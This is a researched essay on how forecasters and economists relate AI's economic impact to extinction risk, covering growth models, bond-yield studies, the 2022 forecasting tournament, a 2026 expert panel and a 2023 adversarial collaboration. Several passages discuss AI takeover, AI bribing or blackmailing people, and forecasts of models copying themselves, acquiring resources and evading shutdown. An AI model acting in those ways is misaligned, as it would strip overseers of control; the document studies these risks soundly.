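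The models leave out spending on safety and waiting until AI is less dangerous. They also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. Still, they show that a person can put a high probability on extinction and want to build AI anyway without contradicting themselves. Some company heads put the risk of doom at 10 to 25%, which is within the range where building AI is worth the risk in Jones's model if curvature is 1, or if it is higher and AI greatly lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such leaders are unusually unafraid of existential risk, or feel that competition forces them to gamble on everyone's behalf.

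Growiec and Prettner tie the boom to the danger more tightly than Jones does. In their chain of four probabilities, explained earlier, AI must take over society's main decisions before either cornucopia or doom can happen. If people stay in charge, the economy still grows faster, but slow human decisions keep growth from exploding. In their model, anyone who expects the biggest boom must therefore also expect people to lose control, and an optimist has to hope that the AI in charge has good goals. Carlsmith's argument for danger includes something close to this loss of control as a premise that an optimist can reject.

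They also calculated the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3% a year and growth of 30% after the takeover, it is 45% at a curvature of 1, but only 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5. (Their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table gives it as a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) They conclude that humanity is investing far too little in making AI safe.

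The very low figure depends heavily on how they value life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum at which life is worth nothing, and the numbers in their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. So economists who agree that boom and extinction both follow from powerful AI can still disagree enormously about whether to take the gamble.

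### What happened to bond yields when new models came out

If the interest-rate argument is right and investors take transformative AI seriously, news of faster AI progress should push long-term bond yields up. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that yields fell around model releases. The first version of the paper covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Around these dates, yields on some US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and were still lower six weeks later.

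To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, the random dates showed movements as extreme as the real ones about 4% of the time, after a correction for the number of bonds tested. With 30 trading days on either side, the figure was about 13%, so the result for the longer window is much less convincing.

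They then sorted the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters' median date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved earlier, but the changes around the other 13 were small and statistically insignificant.

In a simple model like the one behind the interest-rate formula, falling yields mean that investors have come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world so abundant that money no longer matters. It would be strange for good news about AI to have either effect. The size of the fall is also strange. If extreme outcomes were the whole explanation, each release would have cut their yearly probability by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a yearly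 probability at least that high, which is hard to believe of bond investors in 2022 because it adds up to more than an even chance over 30 years.

Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence against this explanation. Extinction before the payout date would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one with the same payout date equally worthless, so a change in the chance of extinction alone would change both prices in the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices moved for bonds of about nine years and longer, so something else must have changed as well.

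An AI boom could lower yields. In Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain it, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, so the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer even though the economy is growing fast. Another explanation, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that rich households save a larger share of their money, so they buy more safe bonds when AI makes them richer.

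These explanations depend on who gets the money, and a different assumption about that can reverse the result. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, which pushes interest rates up. Ownership may also affect actual yields. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared open models, which anyone can download and modify, with closed models, which companies keep to themselves. Long-term yields fell around the releases of closed models and rose around those of open ones. This difference would be hard to explain if yields responded only to AI's growing capabilities.

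Yields also move for many reasons unrelated to AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that one Federal Reserve governor warned that government deficits would push long-run interest rates up, while another argued that tariffs were pushing them down. Halperin pointed out that long-term rates had already risen three or four percentage points since the worst of the Covid recession, probably because of the fight against inflation. AI can also affect rates through ordinary borrowing. Meta sold bonds worth about $27 billion, and companies that borrow on this scale to build data centres may raise interest rates even if no one expects utopia or extinction.

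Compared with swings like these, a tenth of a percentage point is small. Two of the releases came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, which shook the bond market. The windows around the releases also overlap heavily, especially in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 dates. Andrews and Farboodi tried leaving out up to three releases at a time and controlling for economic news and stock-market volatility. The estimates still showed falls around good-news releases, but the falls were no longer statistically significant when some combinations of two or three releases were left out. The finding looks real enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

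Few investors seem to hold either extreme belief. Halperin thinks people in San Francisco are staking tens of billions of dollars on another industrial revolution while financial markets don't expect one soon. Even a large rise in bond yields couldn't show whether the same people were hopeful and afraid, because a yield is a single price produced by everyone's trading. Someone who is sure the market is wrong has limited ways to correct it. They can't collect on a bet about extinction after it happens. They can borrow and spend now, or bet that bond yields will rise, but that bet pays off only if enough other investors come to agree with them while there is still time to enjoy the money.

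## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

Unlike a bond yield, a forecasting tournament shows what each person expects. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI progress and the dangers facing humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, and the other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

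Ezra Karger, an economist who helps run the institute, explained the tournament's origins in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024). People arguing about these risks often quoted a table of personal estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and Karger could find no systematic survey to compare with it. Earlier estimates also defined catastrophe in very different ways, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions.

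The tournament had four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and revised once more. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), notes that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

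The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for accuracy, so for the distant questions they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. Predicting other participants' forecasts requires understanding their opinions, and people who do this well may or may not be good at predicting the future.

### The more worried group expected more from AI

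These are the median forecasts of the two groups:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2046 | 2060 |
| Date when AI has written three New York Times bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| World output grows more than 15% in a single year by 2100 | 25% | 2.75% |

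Extinction here includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, but not a permanent loss of control that most people survive. "Advanced AI" is a much lower bar than AI that can replace human workers. It means a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

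The experts were more worried about AI and also expected it to become capable sooner, so the two beliefs went together across the groups. Karger was more struck by how close the dates were, since both groups expected impressive AI within a few decades. They disagreed far more about economic growth, which Karger called "a key mechanism" behind their disagreement about risk. Someone can expect very capable AI and still think regulation and slow adoption will spread its effects over many years.

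The growth figures are fragile, though. The experts' 25% is the median of a handful of people. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares the tournament answers with those from a closing survey that the institute ran afterwards, without incentives or teamwork. Only five AI experts in the comparison had answered the growth question during the tournament. In the closing survey, 23 AI experts answered it, and their median was 5%, against 3% for superforecasters.

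The same 23 experts gave a 15% chance that such a year of growth would come by 2070, higher than the chance they gave for 2100. This is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same mistake, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The experts expected AI earlier than the superforecasters did, but the inconsistent estimates make it uncertain how much more growth they expected.

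### Supposing that powerful AI arrives

In the closing survey, the institute asked people to suppose that powerful AI had arrived by 2070 and then estimate the risk of human extinction. Their answers help separate disagreement about AI's power from disagreement about its danger.

The tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would. It counted transformative AI as having arrived if world output in one year was more than 15% above the highest level of any earlier year. Superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and AI experts gave it 20%. For transformative AI, superforecasters gave 3.8% and AI experts gave 15%.

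| Extinction estimate (median) | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, supposing nothing | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2100, supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The top row differs from the headline 3% and 0.38% because it covers only people who also answered the closing survey. The institute did not limit the question in the other rows to extinction caused by AI.

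Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when told to suppose either kind of arrival. The formula from the beginning predicts some increase, since supposing arrival sets the capability factor to 100%. If superforecasters had placed all the risk in futures where AGI arrives by 2070, their estimate should have risen nearly eightfold, from 0.225% to 1.7%. It rose to 1%, so they must have placed some of the risk in futures where AGI comes after 2070 or never comes.

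The formula can also show how much of the gap between the groups comes from the capability premise. The chance of AGI by 2070 times the risk if it arrives is 0.13% for superforecasters (13% × 1%) and 1.2% for AI experts (20% × 6%), about nine times as high. The experts' higher estimate of the chance of AGI accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and their higher estimate of the risk accounts for a factor of 6.

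If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 20% probability of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their extinction estimate would have risen from 0.225% to about 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the gap with the experts' 2%. Even if they had become certain of AGI by 2070, their estimate would have reached only 1%, half the experts' unconditional estimate. If the experts had instead accepted the superforecasters' 13%, their estimate would have fallen from 2% to about 1.65%, closing about a fifth of the gap, which makes the capability premise look more important.

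Under a definition based on economic growth, the experts thought transformative AI about four times as likely as the superforecasters did, and thought extinction three times as likely if it came. For extinction following transformative AI, disagreement about power therefore matters slightly more than disagreement about danger. But such extinction makes up only about a fifth of either group's total risk, so swapping the groups' probabilities that transformative AI arrives closes just 5 to 7% of the total gap. Most of the extinction risk that both groups forecast is in futures without a year of 15% economic growth by 2070. That makes sense if AI could become dangerous before it made anyone much richer, or if it arrived later in the century.

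These calculations are rough. They multiply medians, which may not satisfy the formula even when each person's answers do, and some people's answers clearly didn't. People are also bad at expressing tiny probabilities. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one question format and 1 in 15 million with another that used odds.

A larger problem is that two people who both assume AGI is developed may picture different things, such as a cheap and tireless workforce or a system that soon outthinks everyone. Their disagreement then appears in the survey as one about danger. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would be. That is more than the calculation suggests, perhaps because people differed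 in how far beyond the survey's threshold they expected AI to go.

The rows for 2200 suggest that part of the disagreement is about how soon a disaster would come. Given an extra century and assuming AGI, superforecasters tripled their estimate to 3%, while the experts went only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters seem to have thought a disaster, if one came, would take longer. The institute followed up in 2023 with smaller groups of worried and sceptical forecasters, in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

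### Arguments about danger, and gloom in general

The teams' written arguments suggest why people who expected powerful AI still disagreed about the risk. Sceptics often argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. About two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps 10,000 people belong to uncontacted tribes. An AI with some other goal would have little reason to hunt them all down. This objection is much stronger against extinction than against a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and the gap between the groups' forecasts was smaller for such a disaster, at about six times instead of eight.

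The teams also argued about whether people would hand AI control of critical systems. Sceptics thought people would see the risk and refuse. Worried forecasters thought people would hand over control because AI would run those systems much more efficiently. Their fear, like Carlsmith's argument, rests partly on a claim about how useful AI will be.

Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters probably has nothing to do with AI. Experts on nuclear weapons gave a 0.55% chance that nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same, even though nobody in the tournament doubted that nuclear weapons work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and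 biological threats.

This is roughly the pattern Heninger suspected, in which a person's general pessimism affects all their answers. It isn't conclusive, because a person might reasonably think that AI makes pandemics and wars more likely. The experts also weren't pessimistic about everything. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, and they disagreed about risks that had no long historical record.

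Who took part may also matter. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Someone who entered the tournament through that community probably met the arguments for AI's power and for its danger at about the same time. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

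Participants debated for four months, but hardly any changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when the date was too far off for anyone to prove them wrong. If the most worried participants had been worried mainly because they expected rapid progress, their near-term forecasts should have stood out too.

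### Scoring the near-term forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

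This is evidence that the experts were closer to the truth about capabilities. It is only weak evidence about who was right on extinction, because by the calculation above, different chances of AGI explain only a small part of the gap in extinction forecasts. A superforecaster could accept the experts' view of capabilities and remain almost as doubtful about the danger.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, found that the experts' advantage also disappeared across all 38 questions, on which they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts had been too hopeful about clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public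 but no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

The institute then checked whether accurate forecasters had different opinions about the risks by 2100 from less accurate ones. Accuracy over three years had close to zero correlation with forecasts of each long-term risk, so it gives no reason to prefer the worried forecasters or the relaxed ones. The test was weak because it had few questions about AI and most forecasters scored about the same. The next questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and AI experts gave it 9%.

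### Shorter timelines in 2026

The tournament's forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work at AI companies.

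The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and gave a 75% chance of it by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

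Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2047 for superforecasters and a 60% chance by 2065 for experts. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, since the earlier one required AI that could replace all human labour, including physical work, but the change is still large. Superforecasters also now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do, the reverse of 2022.

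The institute got a cleaner comparison by asking the same people one question twice. In mid-2025 and in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over those nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

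LEAP also asked about harms and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of a major harm event, defined as AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The table shows them alongside answers from the previous round.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040 | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
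| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 | 35% | 62% | 70% |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 42% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

The public expected the least impact from AI, thought serious harm least likely and was the least hopeful about benefits. This fits the idea that belief in AI's power makes people expect both more harm and more good. The match isn't perfect, because superforecasters expected slightly less impact than experts did but more harm and more good. An event that kills 50 people is also far from an existential catastrophe, and a world that uses AI everywhere will have such accidents even if the technology is on the whole safe and fairly ordinary.

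### Did the risk estimates rise too?

If forecasters' views of how dangerous AGI would be had stayed the same, shorter timelines should have raised their extinction estimates. Putting a 60% chance of AGI by 2070 into the 2022 figures would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.225% to about 0.64% and the experts' from 2% to 4%.

LEAP's figures don't show a rise. The closest comparison is the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which the institute asked about in both projects. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked panellists to assume either slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

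| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate for 2100 would presumably lie between 2% and 10%, which is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. LEAP's panel draws on a much wider range of people than the tournament did, and such a panel would probably have given a lower figure in 2022 as well, so the difference doesn't mean that AI experts have become less worried. To find out whether fear rose with expectations, the institute would have to ask the tournament's participants the same questions again.

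The 2026 answers show how much the same group's risk estimates depend on how fast AI advances. The median expert's estimate for 2100 is five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. If faster progress only brought the danger forward, the two estimates should converge for later dates. The ratio between them falls from about 12 by 2030 to 5 by 2050, but it is still 5 by 2100. The panellists attributed the difference to rapid progress leaving governments and societies less time to adapt.

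## The 2023 study that paired worried and sceptical forecasters

The tournament's two groups disagreed about both how likely powerful AI was and how dangerous it would be, which made the two disagreements hard to separate. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study of people who turned out to agree about one kind of AI power but still disagreed enormously about catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

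The institute chose 22 people for their opinions about AI risk. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

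The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Each also had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's view. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts, including a group from DeepMind. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

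| Median forecast | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant areas of cognitive work, by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a single year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

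An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

If catastrophe requires AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, dividing each group's final estimate by its probability that such AI will be developed gives the conditional risk. This is about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Both groups expected such AI, with almost the same probability, but their conditional risks differed by a factor of about 170.

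### Cognitive skill and control over events

Answers to the displacement question explain much of this. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when, if ever, AI would become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The two groups' median answers were 405 years apart, and three of the sceptics said it never would.

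Sceptics gave several reasons why AI might outthink people for centuries without running the world. AI might still need people for some important tasks, as self-driving cars have. Physical skills have been harder to automate than intellectual ones, and an AI would need physical skills to take control of physical resources. People might also build such AI but not use it much, because it costs too much or governments decide against it. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop this kind of AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, and the median worried participant gave 4%.

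Worried participants expected a short gap because human-level AI would speed up AI research. They also doubted that an AI would need robots, since it could act through computer systems or bribe and blackmail people.

So "power" can mean skill at cognitive work or control over events, and someone can expect a great deal of one without much of the other. The groups' forecasts for 2030 show roughly the same division:

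| By 2030 | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% |
| AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
| AI writes better AI-writing software unasked, and deploys it without permission | 10% | 2% |
| Evaluators conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |

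The division isn't perfect, because sceptics also thought AI less likely than the worried group did to write successful phone apps and academic reviews on its own. But they expected at least as much of AI in coding and mathematics as the worried group did, and far less where an AI would be acting against people's wishes.

Sceptics also thought that an AI breakthrough in mathematics would hardly change the risk of catastrophe. The question was whether, by 2030, an AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about whole numbers, or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems that were open in 2023. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's estimate was slightly lower if AI solved one, at 20% instead of 24%.

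Expectations about AI's control over events tracked the fear of catastrophe much better than expectations about its cognitive skill did, partly because the question about control overlaps with the case for danger. Expecting AI to displace humans is close to accepting the disempowerment premise in Carlsmith's argument for that danger. The overlap isn't complete, because some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, and Growiec and Prettner's best outcome also requires AI to take over the main decisions.

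### Would a boom be a bad sign?

The two groups also disagreed about economic growth, which depends on both what AI can do and how far people let it into the economy. Every worried participant put the chance of a year with more than 15% growth by 2070 at 15% or higher, while no sceptic put it above about 11%. Among these 22 people, belief in AI catastrophe and belief in an economic boom almost always went together.

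The two groups still disagreed widely when they assumed the boom would happen. On that assumption, the median worried participant put the chance of catastrophe at 26% and the median sceptic put it at 0.5%. If the sceptics had adopted the worried group's 43% chance of growth and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would have risen only to about 0.27%.

Ten participants thought a boom would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. The worried group split six to five, with the majority thinking a boom would be reassuring.

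One worried participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Vincent, put catastrophe at 60% with the boom and 14% without it. Vincent thought that economically useful AI and world-ending AI have a lot in common. Another, Stella, put catastrophe at 1% with the boom and 20% without it. The question excluded output from AI outside human control, so Stella reasoned that a boom would show people had learned to control very capable systems.

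Vincent and Stella link the boom to the danger for opposite reasons. Vincent sees growth as a sign of AI's power, while Stella sees it as a sign that people have kept control of that power. A survey that only correlated hopes for growth with fears of catastrophe would not show this difference.

### Goals, killing everyone and society's response

The groups disagreed most about what goals a very capable AI would have. Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately about AI causing extinction deliberately, AI causing it by accident, and people causing it by misusing AI.

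| Extinction by 2100 (median) | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |

The worried forecasters' estimate was 600 times the sceptics' for intentional extinction and about 17 times for misuse, where the groups were closest. Both routes need capable AI, but misuse doesn't require the AI to have dangerous goals of its own.

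Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and that few of them require killing everybody. It might be indifferent to people and spend its time on pure mathematics. One sceptic pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes without trying to kill every cockroach on Earth. Deception and violence also take effort and are risky, so an AI might find easier ways to get what it wants.

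Worried participants replied that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that people occupy and use the resources of the whole planet. Even without hating anyone, an AI might treat people as a threat to its plans, or ruin the conditions they need to live while building something else. Rosenberg and colleagues think the sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no compelling reason to think it likely. The sceptics wanted to see real systems behave this way.

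The sceptics' argument that killing everyone is hard explains some of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' estimate rose to 1% and the worried group's was 32%. The ratio between the groups' estimates fell from about 170 to 32, still far more than the difficulty of reaching remote survivors could explain.

The two groups also disagreed about how society would respond. Sceptics expected smaller incidents to frighten people into acting, and thought experts underrated good but imperfect safeguards. Worried participants thought that AI companies were reckless and that competition would keep them that way.

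Events during the study moved some of the worried group towards the sceptics on this point. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. Six worried participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to the political response, including one who went from 60% to 30%. The news therefore explains much of the small convergence in the medians, and the debate may explain little of it.

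Scholars in other adversarial collaborations seem to change their minds more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of them said they had updated their beliefs, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But those scholars could run new experiments together, while the participants in the 2023 study were arguing about the year 2100 and had little new evidence to offer each other.

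### Similar odds over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period, including extinction, AI causing the population to fall by half, and AI causing average life satisfaction to drop below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these harms happens (median) | Worried | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
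| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Subtracting the bottom row from 100% gives the chance of severe harm within the thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

Differences over timelines should produce this pattern, with estimates far apart for an early date and close together for a late one. But the relevant timeline is when AI that controls events would arrive, since the groups agreed about when AI with superior cognitive skill would arrive.

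The groups agree less than the 40% and 30% estimates suggest. The wider set of outcomes includes both extinction and humanity surviving in misery, so the groups may have had different harms in mind. For example, sceptics gave a 4% chance that people misusing AI would cause a large fall in wellbeing before 2100, twice the worried group's estimate, though they thought extinction hundreds of times less likely than the worried group did. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting centuries ahead, and many participants stressed how speculative their answers were.

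### Cruxes, and why the best one closed so little of the gap

In this study, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about catastrophe. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidates, and the institute collected forecasts on several dozen, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The institute then calculated how likely they must think catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

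The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The calculation for the sceptic Blake and the worried Yael, whose result on this question was the median of all 121 possible pairs, shows how this works.

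| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22%, using the geometric mean of the odds. Weighting the two possible gaps by that chance gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point smaller than in 2023. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

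If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the estimates of Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, who is more worried, would move further apart. Their estimates converge on average because both think evaluators probably won't find the abilities, and in that case Yael would become slightly less worried. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake if the abilities were found. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave the finding only a 1% chance.

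Such small effects have a mathematical explanation. A consistent forecaster's current estimate equals the average of the estimates they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. So someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that the answer will raise their estimate to 1% or more. They must therefore consider any event that would convince them of the danger unlikely. If a likely answer to one question could have settled the argument, the two sides would already have been closer.

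The deadline also limits what a crux can do, since most of the worry concerns the seventy years after 2030. People may imagine the same event differently. If an AI resisted being switched off, a worried participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory result that only technically met the wording. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong raised this problem about the best crux. Evading shutdown could mean renting servers from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that someone deletes, or it could mean breaking into secured computing centres, which is much harder.

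For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Whom they trusted depended heavily on which group they were in. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of catastrophe, the median worried participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The best question for sceptics was whether the tournament's superforecasters would come to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change more as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared than as a reason to defer to the people who had changed their minds.

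The two sides also began from different assumptions. Sceptics thought change is usually slow and, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* puts it, the world is fairly resilient to catastrophe. Worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Like Carlsmith and Soares, the two sides also disagreed about whether extinction or survival needs a long chain of events. Sceptics listed everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive.

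Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups understood each other's arguments, because each could summarise the other's case. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list of the worried group's best arguments left out one that the worried group had included in its own list, the claim that survival requires many things to go right.

### Doubts about the sample and the wording

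Each side had eleven people, so one person's answer can shift a median, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that most cruxes couldn't be reliably ranked against each other. The 90% forecast for powerful AI comes from these 22 people, not from the 169 in the tournament, though 80,000 Hours lists it beside the tournament's extinction estimates.

The worried participants were also not a random sample of people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them, and others came through the wider effective altruism community. As with the tournament's experts, their community may partly explain their high forecasts for both growth and catastrophe. Since the institute picked participants by their estimates of catastrophe, the study can't show how common any combination of beliefs is elsewhere.

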